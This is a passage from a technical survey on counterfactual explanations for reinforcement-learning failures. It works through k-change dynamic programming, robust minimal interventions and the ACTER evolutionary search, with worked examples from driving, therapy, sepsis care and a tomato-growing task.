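Let the final state be worth 1 if the car has not crashed and 0 if it has, with no other rewards. Then $h$ is the probability of avoiding the crash.

The calculation starts with the last decision. With no changes left, the car must carry on, so $h$ is 0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the situation. With one change left, it can take the best action in each row, so $h$ is 0.4, 0.9 or 0.8.

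At the first decision, with one change allowed, the car's chance of avoiding failure is 0.4 if it carries on and keeps the change for later. If it brakes now, it has to carry on afterwards, and its chance is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.48$. So the best single change is to brake at once. With two changes allowed, braking first gives a chance of $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.86$.

The two-change solution is to brake first, then brake again if there is a gap ahead or move right if a van is close behind. No fixed sequence of two actions does as well; braking twice gives 0.58, and braking then moving right gives 0.74. The algorithm therefore returns a counterfactual policy, which assigns an action to each combination of state, time and number of changes already used. To present it to a person, Tsirtsis and colleagues run many replays under the policy and list the action sequences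 that occur.

If only one action can change, the answer is always a single fixed sequence of actions, because the replay follows the record up to that change and uses the recorded actions afterwards. If two or more can change, the answer can branch, because later changes can depend on the state the replay reaches after the first. On artificial tasks with very uncertain transitions, the number of different sequences grew rapidly with $k$, the number of changes allowed, so Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend a small $k$ when people have to read the results.

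### Rearranging a course of therapy

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the method on records from a clinical trial of treatments for mild to moderate depression. They used the records of 73 patients who had each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. At each session, the therapist chose a theme and the patient filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms. The state was the severity of the depression, on five levels from 0 to 4, and the action was one of 11 themes. Each session earned a reward of 5 minus the severity level. The search could choose a theme at a given severity level only if a therapist in the trial had used it at that level.

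Allowing three action changes raised the expected total reward only modestly for most patients, but by more than 3% for one in five. Allowing more changes added little. With up to $k = 4$ changes allowed, there were fewer than ten different sequences per patient on average, few enough for a therapist to read. Choosing each change for its immediate benefit gave worse results than the dynamic program, especially when $k$ was small. Random changes did more harm as their number grew.

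The small gains are weak evidence for Tsirtsis and colleagues' conclusion that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect. The 73 patients provide at most 1,387 steps from one session to the next, or about 25 for each combination of severity and theme. The model also assumes in advance that severity rarely moves by more than one level at a time. A model that can barely distinguish the effects of different themes will predict that changing the theme makes little difference.

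The results for single patients are more useful. For one patient, the expected gain was 9.5%, and most of the suggested changes were at three time steps. The first was when the patient's depression began to worsen again after improving. The policy replaced some sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on planning rewarding activities. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because questioning negative thoughts is very difficult when symptoms are severe. This is one expert's opinion of one case, and Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test whether therapists learn from seeing such explanations.

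### When states are continuous

Five levels of severity summarize a patient only coarsely. In intensive care, the state consists of measurements such as blood pressure. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the $k$-change problem to continuous states like these.

In one respect continuous states make the problem easier. In their experiments, each measurement follows an equation of the form

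$$s_{t+1} = \mu(s_t, a_t) + \sigma(s_t, a_t)\, u_t$$

where neural networks supply the predicted value $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$. Suppose the model predicted an organ-failure score of 8 with a spread of 2, and the patient scored 10. The noise must have been $u = (10 - 8)/2 = 1$. If the prediction under another dose is 7 with a spread of 1.5, the patient would have scored $7 + 1.5 \times 1 = 8.5$. Only one value of the noise fits the record, so the replay has a single outcome and the best answer is a fixed list of actions.

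Models that fit the same transition probabilities all give the same replay if each measurement has its own noise and determines that noise uniquely. They agree because they assume that luck stays the same whichever action is taken, so a patient who did worse than nine in ten similar patients on one dose would also have done worse than nine in ten on any other. A patient who is allergic to only one of two drugs would violate this assumption. Shared luck in the braking example is an assumption of the same type.

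The search becomes much harder when states are real numbers. Dynamic programming is fast when many action sequences lead to the same few states, because it calculates each state's value only once per step. With real-valued states, almost every sequence leads to a different state, so there are almost no calculations to reuse. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Their proof shows that a fast solution would also solve the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same total.

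To make the search manageable in practice, they assume that the environment is Lipschitz-continuous:

$$\lVert g(s,a,u) - g(s',a,u) \rVert \le K_{a,u}\, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here $g$ gives the next state, and $K_{a,u}$ is a constant for each action and noise value. If two patients have similar measurements, the same treatment and the same noise value, they will still be similar at the next step. The reward must vary smoothly in the same way. These assumptions are reasonable for blood pressure over a few hours, but less so for traffic, where two cars ten centimetres apart can be in very different states a second later if one of them clips a lorry.

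The search uses A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the best path through a graph. Each node is a state, a time and the number of changes used so far. The algorithm extends the node with the highest sum of the reward already earned and an estimate of the reward still available. The estimate must never be too low, or the algorithm could discard the best path. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez calculate upper limits on the remaining reward for a set of reference states, taken from the record and from 2,000 random alternatives. For any other state, the Lipschitz assumption limits how much higher the remaining reward can be than at a reference state, based on the distance between the two.

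In the worst case, A\* still has to try every possible sequence, but it did much better in tests. With 12 steps, 25 actions and three changes, there are more than 3 million possible sequences, and the search took about as much work as checking 7,355 of them.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez applied the method to 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis, whose records covered 10 to 20 four-hour periods. Each action combined one of five doses of intravenous fluids with one of five doses of vasopressors. The aim was to lower the patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, summed over the whole episode. With three action changes, the median improvement was 5%. For 176 patients, about 1% of the total, the method found a sequence that would have lowered the score by at least 15%. One of these sequences, with an improvement of 19.9%, had more fluids early on and vasopressors in place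 of some of the later fluids. They cite a study that links early fluids to lower mortality, but they call the case anecdotal.

They suggest sending the 176 cases to experts, which is better than treating them as errors. The model assumes that nothing outside the record influenced both the treatment and its effect. Doctors tend to give vasopressors to the patients who worry them most, and if the reason for the worry is missing from the record, the drugs will look more harmful than they are. A search through millions of sequences also tends to pick out those where the model overestimates the outcome, so some of the largest improvements may come from faults in the model, like the missing glucose levels described earlier.

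### The fewest changes that are sure to be enough

Both methods rely on a single causal model. Lally and colleagues, in their paper on statistical and causal uncertainties, instead use their bounds on counterfactual probabilities. They also reverse the problem by fixing a target $\lambda$ for the expected return and looking for the fewest action changes that reach it. A minimal robust intervention is a counterfactual policy that changes at most $k^*$ actions and achieves at least $\lambda$ under every model within the bounds, where $k^*$ is the smallest number of changes for which such a policy exists.

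To find it, they keep the counter and add a worst case at every step:

$$V(s,t,c) = \max_a \Bigl\{ R(s,a) + \min_{\tilde P} \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s', t+1, c') \Bigr\}$$

The number of changes left, $c'$, is $c$ if $a$ is the recorded action and $c - 1$ otherwise. The minimum is over all transition probabilities within the bounds. They run the calculation for $c = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, and $k^*$ is the first value of $c$ for which the result reaches the target.

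In the two-decision drive, suppose that braking leaves a gap ahead with a probability anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, while the other probabilities are exact. In the worst case, 0.4, one change gives a $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.42$ chance of avoiding the crash, and two changes give $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.84$. If the target is a 45% chance, a robust answer therefore requires two changes, although one would be enough under the single model with a probability of 0.6, where it gives 0.48.

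Lally and colleagues show that the number of changes needed depends on the target in GridWorld, a four-by-four grid with a goal in one corner and a fire in the middle. In one episode, the agent walked into the fire. With one change, the policy alters the agent's second action so that it moves back towards the start. Most replays then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. With two changes, the policy instead alters the action that led into the fire, and over 60% of replays reach the goal, even under transition probabilities chosen to be unfavourable. A developer who only wants the agent to avoid the fire would therefore be advised to change a different action from one who wants it to reach the goal.

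They also compared their policies with policies based on the Gumbel-max model. For each task, they learned transition probabilities from 100,000 simulated runs, then took 100 episodes in which the agent often acted at random. The policies could change all but one of the recorded actions. The table gives the average return in the worst case over all models compatible with the true probabilities.

| Task | Best possible with exact probabilities | Lally and colleagues | Gumbel-max |
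|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, fairly predictable | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, very random | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.80 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent earns 100 for reaching a frisbee and loses 100 for falling into a hole. In the worst case, the Gumbel-max policies have slightly negative returns overall, while the robust policies' returns stay clearly positive. This comparison again favours the robust policies, because they were built for the worst case. Returns also varied widely between episodes. If the Gumbel-max model were correct for a task, its policies would do better than these figures suggest.

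The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated $k^*$, particularly in the predictable GridWorld and in Aircraft, where one plane has to avoid another. This is a serious fault in an explanation of failure. Telling a developer that one different action would have been enough, when reaching the target for certain takes three, makes the failure look easier to avoid than it was and leads to an incomplete repair.

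The robust method can make the opposite mistake and change more actions than necessary. It chooses the worst probabilities separately for each step, state and action, so it also guards against combinations that no single causal model could produce. This may affect the policies in the sepsis and Aircraft tasks, which have more states and had wider estimated ranges. The guarantee also depends on the stability and monotonicity assumptions behind the bounds, so it does not cover opposed luck.

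Lally and colleagues relate their interventions to actual causes, since both concern sets of actions that would have changed the outcome. But an actual cause is defined for one known set of chance events, while a robust intervention has to work on average when the chance events are partly unknown. They also point out that the method can be applied to a success, where it finds the fewest action changes that would have led to failure and so shows which actions the success depended on.

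### Is one change one unit of effort?

All these methods count each changed action as one change, however large the difference. In the sepsis study, raising the fluids by one level counts the same as stopping them and giving the maximum dose of vasopressors. On the motorway, slowing down slightly counts the same as swerving across a lane.

The number of changes also depends on how often the agent makes decisions. Three seconds of braking, which a driver would consider a single action, counts as three changes for a car that makes one decision per second and 30 for a car that makes ten. A search limited to three changes would find this option only for the first car.

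The dynamic program could easily account for some changes being harder than others. The counter could hold a budget, and each change could subtract a whole number that reflects its difficulty. Choosing those numbers is hard, as it was for the loan applicant's pay rise and savings.

Kazemi and colleagues object to counting changes against the recorded actions, because a recorded action may no longer make sense once the replay has left the recorded path. Suppose the car moved right at second 12 in the recording, but in the replay it is already in the right-hand lane by second 10. Any sensible action at second 12 may then count as a change. A trained agent would also follow its policy in a new situation rather than repeat its old actions. A developer who wants to know how often someone would have had to override the agent should therefore compare each action with what the policy would choose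 in the new state. The same recursion can do this with $\pi(s)$ in place of $a_{T-r}$.

One can also count changes to the policy instead of the episode. *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest modification to a strategy that makes it reach desirable states with high probability. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) distinguishes this approach from the search for paths that differ in at most $k$ actions. The two counts can be very different. If the car tailgates in every traffic jam, correcting one rule in its policy may change 50 actions in a single drive. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) defines minimal explanations for any measure of distance between strategies, including a count of their differences.

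The unweighted count of changed actions is easiest to defend as a measure of how much attention a reviewer needs. A clinician reviewing a patient's treatment has time to look closely at three moments, but not at 20. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the count to select the steps an expert should inspect.

### What the methods need

The dynamic programs require a model with a manageable number of states and a probability for every transition. Lally and colleagues estimate the probabilities from data, but they assume that the investigator already knows which transitions are possible. Their largest tasks are the sepsis simulation, in which each of four vital signs takes one of three values, and the Aircraft grid. Building the bounds for one Aircraft episode took 10 seconds. The continuous method doesn't need a list of states, but it requires smooth dynamics and its own assumption about luck. Investigators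 can't apply any of these methods directly to a driving agent whose input is camera images.

The investigator also has to express failure as low reward. If a failure ends the episode, a reward of −1 for failing and 0 otherwise makes the expected return equal to minus the probability of failure. Using the rewards the agent was trained on is riskier. With the default motorway rewards, driving for three seconds at 30 metres per second instead of 20 adds 1.2 to the return, while a collision subtracts only 1. A search that covers only the last few seconds before the impact could therefore rank a fast drive that crashes above a slow one that does not.

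When the model is too large for these methods, an investigator with a simulator can run an evolutionary search over action sequences, but the search doesn't guarantee that its solution uses the fewest possible changes.

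## Searching for several alternative action sequences in a simulator

ACTER, the method that Gajcin and Dusparic tested on motorway crashes, uses a simulator to search for alternative action sequences. It works with any policy and returns several ways to avoid a failure.

### What the search starts from

ACTER takes as input a failure function, the last $k$ actions before the failure, and a simulator that can return to the state $x_{n-k}$ where those actions began. Gajcin and Dusparic set the horizon $k$ to 5 for motorway crashes and 10 for a simulated farm where an agent grows a tomato plant.

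The simulator runs each alternative many times. One run repeats the chance events of the failed episode to test whether the alternative would have prevented that failure. The other runs draw new chance events to estimate how often it would work in different traffic. Not every simulator supports such reruns. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* had to add a function that resets the simulation to an earlier state before it could explain its bike-sharing agent.

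To repeat the chance events, a simulator should reuse the same random numbers for the other drivers rather than replay their recorded movements. If it replayed the movements, the driver behind would not react when the agent braked, and might run into it.

### Five criteria for a good alternative

ACTER's five criteria are meant to exclude explanations that are true but unusable, such as that the car would not have crashed if it had never moved, which is true of almost any crash. Let $a_{n-i}$ be the action taken $i$ steps before the failure and $a^*_{n-i}$ the action that replaces it. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise.

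Validity requires that the alternative sequence $A^*$ avoids the failure when the chance events of the episode, $P_T$, stay the same:

$$F\bigl(A^*(x_{n-k})\,|\,P_T\bigr) = 0$$

Here $A^*(x_{n-k})$ is the state that the sequence leads to. The formula checks only that state, so a sequence counts as valid even if the car would hit the lorry one second later. Some valid alternatives may therefore delay a crash without preventing it.

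Proximity measures how far the new actions are from the old ones, and sparsity counts the changes:

$$P = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i & \text{for discrete actions} \\[4pt] \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_{n-i} - a^*_{n-i}| & \text{for continuous actions} \end{cases} \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i$$

Proximity and sparsity should both be small. They differ when actions are quantities, such as litres of water, because one large change can increase proximity more than several small ones. In the motorway example, where actions are discrete, proximity is sparsity divided by $k$, so it adds no information. Gajcin and Dusparic hope to find a better measure of proximity for discrete actions.

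The fourth criterion is the probability of avoiding the failure when the simulator draws new chance events $W$:

$$S_t = \Pr_W\bigl[F\bigl(A^*(x_{n-k})\,|\,W\bigr) = 0\bigr]$$

Gajcin and Dusparic call this stochastic uncertainty, although a high value means that the alternative is reliable. Robustness is a clearer name.

The last criterion, recency, should favour changes shortly before the failure. People who imagine how an event could have turned out differently tend to undo the most recent steps, and advice to brake a moment earlier is more useful than advice never to have entered the street. The printed formula is

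$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i \cdot \frac{2}{k(k+1)}$$

As printed, this formula for recency gives every changed action the same weight, so it equals sparsity multiplied by a constant and can't favour recent changes. With $k = 5$, a single change scores $2/30 = 0.067$ whether it comes one second or five seconds before the crash.

The formula has probably lost a factor of $i$. The numbers from 1 to $k$ add up to $k(k+1)/2$, so the version

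$$R = \frac{2}{k(k+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} i\, d_i$$

runs from 0 for no changes to 1 for changing everything, which is the range that Gajcin and Dusparic say they intended. The printed version can't exceed 0.33 when $k = 5$. Their results also fit the corrected version better. Five simpler methods that each changed one action per crash had average recency scores between 0.09 and 0.31. The printed formula would give all of them 0.067, whereas the corrected one allows anything from 0.067 to 0.333.

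### Scoring two alternatives by hand

Suppose a car speeds up, then carries on for four seconds and hits the lorry in front. The table shows two invented alternatives that would have avoided this crash.

| Seconds before the crash | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the car did | Speed up | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Late braking | Speed up | Carry on | Carry on | Slow down | Carry on |
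| Early lane change | Carry on | Carry on | Move right | Carry on | Carry on |

Suppose also that the simulator runs each sequence 20 times with new traffic. Braking late avoids a crash in 13 runs, and changing lanes early avoids one in 18.

| Criterion | Late braking | Early lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Yes | Yes |
| Proximity (lower is better) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 1 | 2 |
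| Robustness (higher is better) | 13/20 = 0.65 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Recency as printed (lower is better) | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Recency as corrected (lower is better) | 2/15 = 0.133 | (5 + 3)/15 = 0.533 |

Late braking is simpler and more recent, but it relied more on luck, so the choice between the two alternatives depends on what the user cares about.

The robustness scores are for fixed lists of actions, so in the early lane change, the car moves to the right after two seconds even if there is a van there in the new traffic. A counterfactual policy like those of Tsirtsis and colleagues could react to the van, but it would be harder to explain in a sentence.

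### How the search finds them

ACTER searches with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. For a motorway crash it works as follows:

1. Make 50 copies of the failed sequence and randomly change some of the actions in each.
2. Produce 50 new sequences by choosing parents from the population, combining parts of their action lists, and randomly changing a few actions.
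3. Replay each sequence in the simulator and score it on the five criteria.
4. Put the old and new sequences together, sort them, and keep the best 50.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there have been five generations.

The sorting depends on dominance, where one sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose a third alternative has the car carry on instead of speeding up, then slow down a second later, and avoids a crash in 17 of 20 runs. It changes two actions, like the early lane change, but is less robust (0.85) and less recent (0.6), so the early lane change dominates it. Neither late braking nor the early lane change dominates the other.

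The sequences that no other sequence dominates form the first front. The algorithm sets them aside, and the sequences that are undominated among the rest form the second front, and so on. It fills the next generation with whole fronts, starting from the best. If the last front is too large to fit, the algorithm picks the sequences whose scores are farthest from their neighbours' scores. This keeps the population from filling up with near-copies of one solution.

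The algorithm treats proximity, sparsity, robustness and recency as objectives it can trade against each other, and validity as a constraint every answer must satisfy. If validity were only another objective, the recorded sequence would be a candidate answer, since it needs no changes and so has perfect proximity, sparsity and recency.

The constraint gives the search little guidance, however, because a sequence either fails or does not. If all the early candidates crash, the algorithm can't tell which came closest to avoiding a crash. With 50 sequences and five generations, it also tries at most about 300 of the 3,125 possible sequences.

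### Why offer more than one answer?

A weighted sum like the one in RACCER's tree search requires someone to choose the weights, and a user with other priorities has to run the search again. Some reasonable compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose the best sequence with one change leaves a 40% risk of crashing, the best with two leaves 35%, and the best with three leaves 10%. If the sum is the risk plus $w$ for each change, two changes give a lower sum than one only if $w$ is below 0.05, and a lower sum than three only if $w$ is above 0.25. No weight satisfies both conditions, but a user willing to make at most two changes would want the two-change sequence. NSGA-II can return all three sequences.

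Gajcin and Dusparic propose three measures of how much choice a set of answers offers. Coverage is the average number of alternatives per failure. Action diversity adds up the distances between the alternatives for each failure, then averages over failures. For discrete actions, the distance between two sequences is the share of steps at which they differ. Late braking and the early lane change differ at three of five steps, a distance of 0.6. The third measure, counterfactual property diversity, compares their scores instead:

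$$\text{distance}(A_1, A_2) = \sum_{c} \bigl(c(A_1) - c(A_2)\bigr)^2$$

where $c$ runs over the criteria. If sparsity is expressed as a share of the five actions and recency is corrected, the two alternatives are $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.4^2 \approx 0.30$ apart. A high value means that the user can choose between different trade-offs, for example between fewer changes and more certainty.

Neither distance measures whether a person would regard two answers as different advice. Braking four seconds before the crash and braking three seconds before it differ at two steps out of five. Braking and changing lanes at those moments also differ at two steps, but only this second pair gives a driver who does not want to slow down an alternative to braking. The formulas for action and property diversity also add up the distances between all pairs instead of averaging them, so a method can raise its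 score by returning more sequences, even if they are no further apart.

### Motorway crashes and dead tomato plants

In the motorway task, Gajcin and Dusparic applied ACTER to all 247 crashes. At each step of the farm task, the agent either gives a tomato plant one to ten litres of water or harvests it. The weather is random. They ran the trained agent 2,000 times, and the plant died in 62 runs from too much water, too little water or a late harvest.

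They compared ACTER with five methods for finding important moments, extending each method to suggest alternative actions. Each method picks one moment, tries random replacements for the action taken then, and keeps those that avoid the failure. One picks the moment using the HIGHLIGHTS measure of how much is at stake, two use how certain or uncertain the agent was, and two look for low points in reward or high points in the agent's estimate of how good its situation was.

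ACTER found an alternative for 89% of the crashes, while the best of the other methods found one for 53%. On the farm, it found one for all 62 dead plants, while the best of the others found one for 92% of them.

The motorway result shows that searching over whole sequences finds more alternatives than a single guess about where the agent went wrong, but it doesn't show that the search needs to be evolutionary. Each of the other methods could change the action at only one moment, so it had at most four replacements to try, while ACTER could try about 300 sequences. A fairer comparison would include a program that tries every change to a single action. With five moments and four replacements for each, this would take only 20 replays per crash and would find every alternative that any of those five methods could find. ACTER's alternatives changed 1.5 actions on average, so about half of them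 or more must have changed only one.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe ACTER as the first method, to their knowledge, that offers a sequence of actions to prevent an unwanted outcome. This claim is hard to reconcile with their own discussion of earlier work by Tsirtsis and colleagues, which also searches for such sequences. They say the earlier method handles only discrete actions, doesn't produce a diverse set of answers and requires failure to show up as low reward. These are good reasons to want another method, but the experiments don't compare ACTER with the earlier searches.

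### Was it uncertainty or timing?

On the motorway, the most successful of the simpler methods changed the action the agent was least certain about. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the agent crashed because of actions it was not confident about, but the methods' recency scores suggest another explanation. Each of these methods changed only one action, so if the corrected formula is right, multiplying a score by 15 gives the average time between that action and the crash.

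| Moment at which the method changes the action | Average steps before the crash | Crashes avoided | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is most certain | 1.4 | 15% | 0.62 |
| Reward reaches a low point | 1.8 | 20% | 0.61 |
| Most is at stake (HIGHLIGHTS) | 2.7 | 23% | 0.66 |
| Agent is least certain | 3.8 | 53% | 0.75 |
| Estimated value reaches a high point | 4.7 | 44% | 0.76 |

The two methods that intervened earliest avoided the most crashes and had the most robust alternatives. Changing actions at uncertain moments may therefore have worked because there was still time to avoid the crash, not because uncertainty caused it. The averages don't settle the question because they include only the crashes each method avoided. Comparing certain and uncertain decisions made the same number of seconds before a crash could settle it.

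The table also suggests that recency conflicts with the other aims. People may prefer explanations that change the last action, but by then it is often too late to prevent the failure, and a last-second escape depends more on luck.

### How robust are the alternatives?

ACTER's motorway alternatives had an average robustness of 0.85, against at most 0.76 for the other methods. ACTER is the only one that optimises this score, so some advantage is unsurprising. Each average covers only the crashes for which the method found an alternative. ACTER found one for 89% of the crashes, presumably including harder ones, so the comparison may understate its advantage.

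A more basic problem is that the original actions have no robustness score. These crashes were partly bad luck, and the same actions might often have ended safely in new traffic. An alternative that avoids a crash in 85% of runs halves the risk if the original actions avoid one in 70%, but if they also avoid one in 85%, it improves only the episode it was chosen to fix. Rerunning the original actions with new chance events would help distinguish these cases.

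A robustness of 0.85 is an average over whatever traffic the simulator generates. Lally and colleagues provide a worst-case guarantee, which is stronger but requires a small model.

In the farm task, the results table gives a robustness of 0.0 for ACTER and every other method that found an alternative, so it doesn't support Gajcin and Dusparic's claim that ACTER had the best robustness in both tasks. Taken literally, the zeros mean that none of the alternatives would have saved the plant in any other weather. This is odd, because Gajcin and Dusparic also report that harvesting earlier often prevents the plant's death, and an earlier harvest should work in most weather. The zeros may be a mistake in the calculation or the table, which also lists ACTER's recency on the farm as 35, although the score can't exceed 1.

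The farm alternatives were also more complicated than they needed to be. ACTER changed 4.2 of the ten actions on average, while the HIGHLIGHTS method saved 92% of the plants by changing only one action. ACTER's average proximity was also worse, at 0.14 compared with 0.10. An alternative with several changes belongs among the final answers only if it beats the one-change solution on some criterion, and if robustness is zero for every alternative, that criterion must be proximity or recency. ACTER probably missed many simple solutions. It tried about 1,100 sequences per plant, while ten steps with 11 choices each allow about 26 billion, even if the agent can pour only whole litres.

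Harvesting early also shows how much the choice of failure function matters. The function used here checks only whether the plant dies, so harvesting before the tomatoes are ripe counts as a success. A farmer would want a lost harvest to count as a failure too.

### More answers, but how different?

ACTER scored highest on all three diversity measures. On the motorway, it returned 2.36 alternatives per crash, while the other methods returned between 1.23 and 1.72. Its action diversity was 0.37, compared with at most 0.15 for the others, and its property diversity was 0.19, compared with at most 0.13.

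The other methods had little chance of scoring well on diversity. All their alternatives for a crash change the same action, so any two differ at one of five steps, a distance of 0.2. ACTER could change any action, and it also produced more alternatives, which raised its totals further. The result confirms that ACTER offers more choice than methods that can change the action at only one step, but not that NSGA-II is especially good at finding diverse answers. Comparing ACTER with a program that tries all the sequences and keeps the non-dominated ones would test that better.

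In the farm environment, ACTER returned 2.04 alternatives per plant, but they hardly differed, with an action diversity of 0.09 and a property diversity of 0.01. Gajcin and Dusparic explain that the only real remedy was often to harvest earlier. In such cases, a second alternative gives the user little new information.

### The crashes that ACTER could not prevent

ACTER found no alternative for 11% of the motorway crashes, or about 27. For each one, either nothing the car could have done in the last five seconds would have prevented the crash, or the search missed a sequence that would have. The difference matters to a developer because if the crash was already unavoidable by then, the mistake came earlier or was not the agent's. When an incomplete search finds no alternative, the developer can't tell whether the failure had zero regret, in the sense of *WhatIf*.

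On the motorway, a complete search could establish whether any five-step sequence avoids a given crash. Trying all 3,125 sequences for each of the 27 crashes takes about 84,000 replays of five steps each, or 422,000 simulated steps, compared with 200,000 for training the agent. If none of the sequences avoided a crash, the developer would know that the horizon has to be longer. A complete search soon becomes impractical at longer horizons, since ten steps already give almost 10 million sequences. An evolutionary search is more useful there, although, as with RACCER, failing to find a sequence doesn't prove that none exists.

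### What came after ACTER

ACTER has influenced later work mostly through its search method. Gajcin's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists ACTER as a paper under review and leaves it out of the main work. The thesis instead develops RACCER-Rewind, which also uses NSGA-II. RACCER-Rewind doesn't replace ACTER, because it searches for a different decision rather than a way to avoid a failure.

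RACCER-Rewind does have a working recency measure. Temporal distance counts every action from the first change to the end of the sequence, whether or not the later actions change. Late braking scores 2 and the early lane change scores 5. Sequences whose first change comes later get lower, better scores, and further changes after the first don't raise the score. This is consistent with Kazemi and colleagues' objection to counting changes against the recorded actions.

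Gajcin acknowledges that NSGA-II takes a lot of computation and that someone has to tune the population size and horizon for each task. The thesis also reports that its methods perform poorly in environments with many possible actions. In the bike-sharing simulation, where each action combines two stations and a number of bikes, RACCER-Rewind used 100 sequences and 24 generations, far more than ACTER used on the motorway. Although the algorithm can produce several explanations, it returned only one per state, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*.

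*Test-Driven RL*, a project proposal from Trinity College Dublin, would use ACTER and RACCER to build test suites for trained agents. Its research question is whether a search guided by counterfactuals finds a more informative and representative set of failures than random inputs or deliberately disturbed states. The proposal presents this as a new use of existing methods rather than a new kind of explanation. Testing may suit ACTER well because a developer can run many tests automatically and check each result in the simulator.

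ACTER's most restrictive requirement is the simulator. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that a model learned from recorded data could replace it, but leave this to future work. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests a version of the idea for single actions. After observing one step, a planner has to find the command that would have reached a goal from the same starting state under the same disturbance, for example the heading that would have brought a boat to its target. The planner succeeded in 35 to 69% of cases, depending on the task, when it used a learned model that took the observed outcome into account. With the true simulator but without the outcome, it succeeded in only 14 to 23%, because it didn't know what disturbance had occurred.

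Two more attempts at the same event raised the learned model's success rate to between 51% and 97%. This is encouraging for investigators who have a recording but no simulator. However, the model had to predict only one step correctly. Replaying a five-second crash requires five predictions in a row, and errors in the first can affect the rest.

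## Turning a past failure into advice for future episodes

A replay can show that a different action would have prevented a particular crash. A developer needs more than that to prevent the next crash, because the traffic will be different and the action may have worked in the replay only by luck.

### A gamble that would have won

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.05 and −5 otherwise, so its expected value is $0.05 \times 10 - 0.95 \times 5 = -4.25$. The agent takes the safe action, and we then see from the draw that the gamble would have won.

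| | Winning draw (5%) | Losing draw (95%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 10 | −5 | −4.25 |
| Better action, chosen after the draw | 10 | 1 | 1.45 |

The best counterfactual for this episode is to gamble. This correctly explains why the agent earned 1 when it could have had 10, but it is bad advice for future episodes. No policy can achieve the average of 1.45 in the last row, because the agent has to choose before the draw.

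Looking at more episodes doesn't necessarily help. If the agent takes the safe action in 1,000 episodes and a developer searches each one for an action that would have done better, the search will find one in about 50 episodes, and it will always be the gamble. In the other 950 or so, the gamble would have lost, so the search produces no explanation, and the developer is left with about 50 explanations that all give the same bad advice.

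The search by Tsirtsis and colleagues would also choose the gamble if the replay kept the winning draw. Lally and colleagues' minimal robust interventions allow for uncertainty about the causal model, but they too are fitted to the chance events of the recorded episode. ACTER's robustness score is computed with newly drawn chance events, so it would show that the gamble works one time in 20.

Explaining one outcome is therefore a different task from advising on the next decision. Advice must use only what the agent could have known when it acted, and it must still work when chance events turn out differently. "The car should have moved left, because the van there was about to slow down" may correctly explain a crash, but no driver could have known that the van would slow down. A driver can follow the advice "Leave more room behind lorries", and a developer can test it in new traffic.

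Sometimes the luck of one episode does carry over to the next. In the boat example from *Counterfactual World Models*, the disturbance is an unseen current. To estimate where another heading would have taken the boat, the method adds the predicted difference between the two headings to the observed outcome:

$$\hat z(a') = z_{\text{observed}} + \mu(a') - \mu(a)$$

Here $\mu$ is the world model's average prediction for a heading. Suppose the model predicts that the boat will end up 4 metres left of its target on the first heading and 1 metre right on the second. The boat takes the first heading and ends up 6 metres left. The current must have pushed it 2 metres left, so on the second heading it would have ended up 1 metre left of the target.

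The 5-metre difference between the headings is useful on any crossing, but the 2-metre push is useful next time only if the current is still the same. The paper finds that an observed outcome helps with the same event or a persistent fault, but not with later, independent disturbances. For example, if a car's brakes pull to one side, its last drive is a good guide to its next one.

The formula also suggests that hindsight is most misleading when the effect of luck depends on the action. If luck adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the agent does, the action with the best outcome in hindsight was also the best choice beforehand. In the gamble, luck affects only one of the two actions, so a winning draw reverses their ranking.

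### Training a policy on recorded episodes

One way to avoid depending on the luck of a single episode is to change the policy instead of one sequence of actions. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng do this for actions that are quantities, such as doses of insulin. They measure how far a new sequence of actions $a'$ is from the recorded sequence $a$ by adding up the relative changes:

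$$D = \sum_{i} \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Doubling a large dose counts about the same as doubling a small one, but giving any insulin at a step with no recorded dose can count as a very large change.

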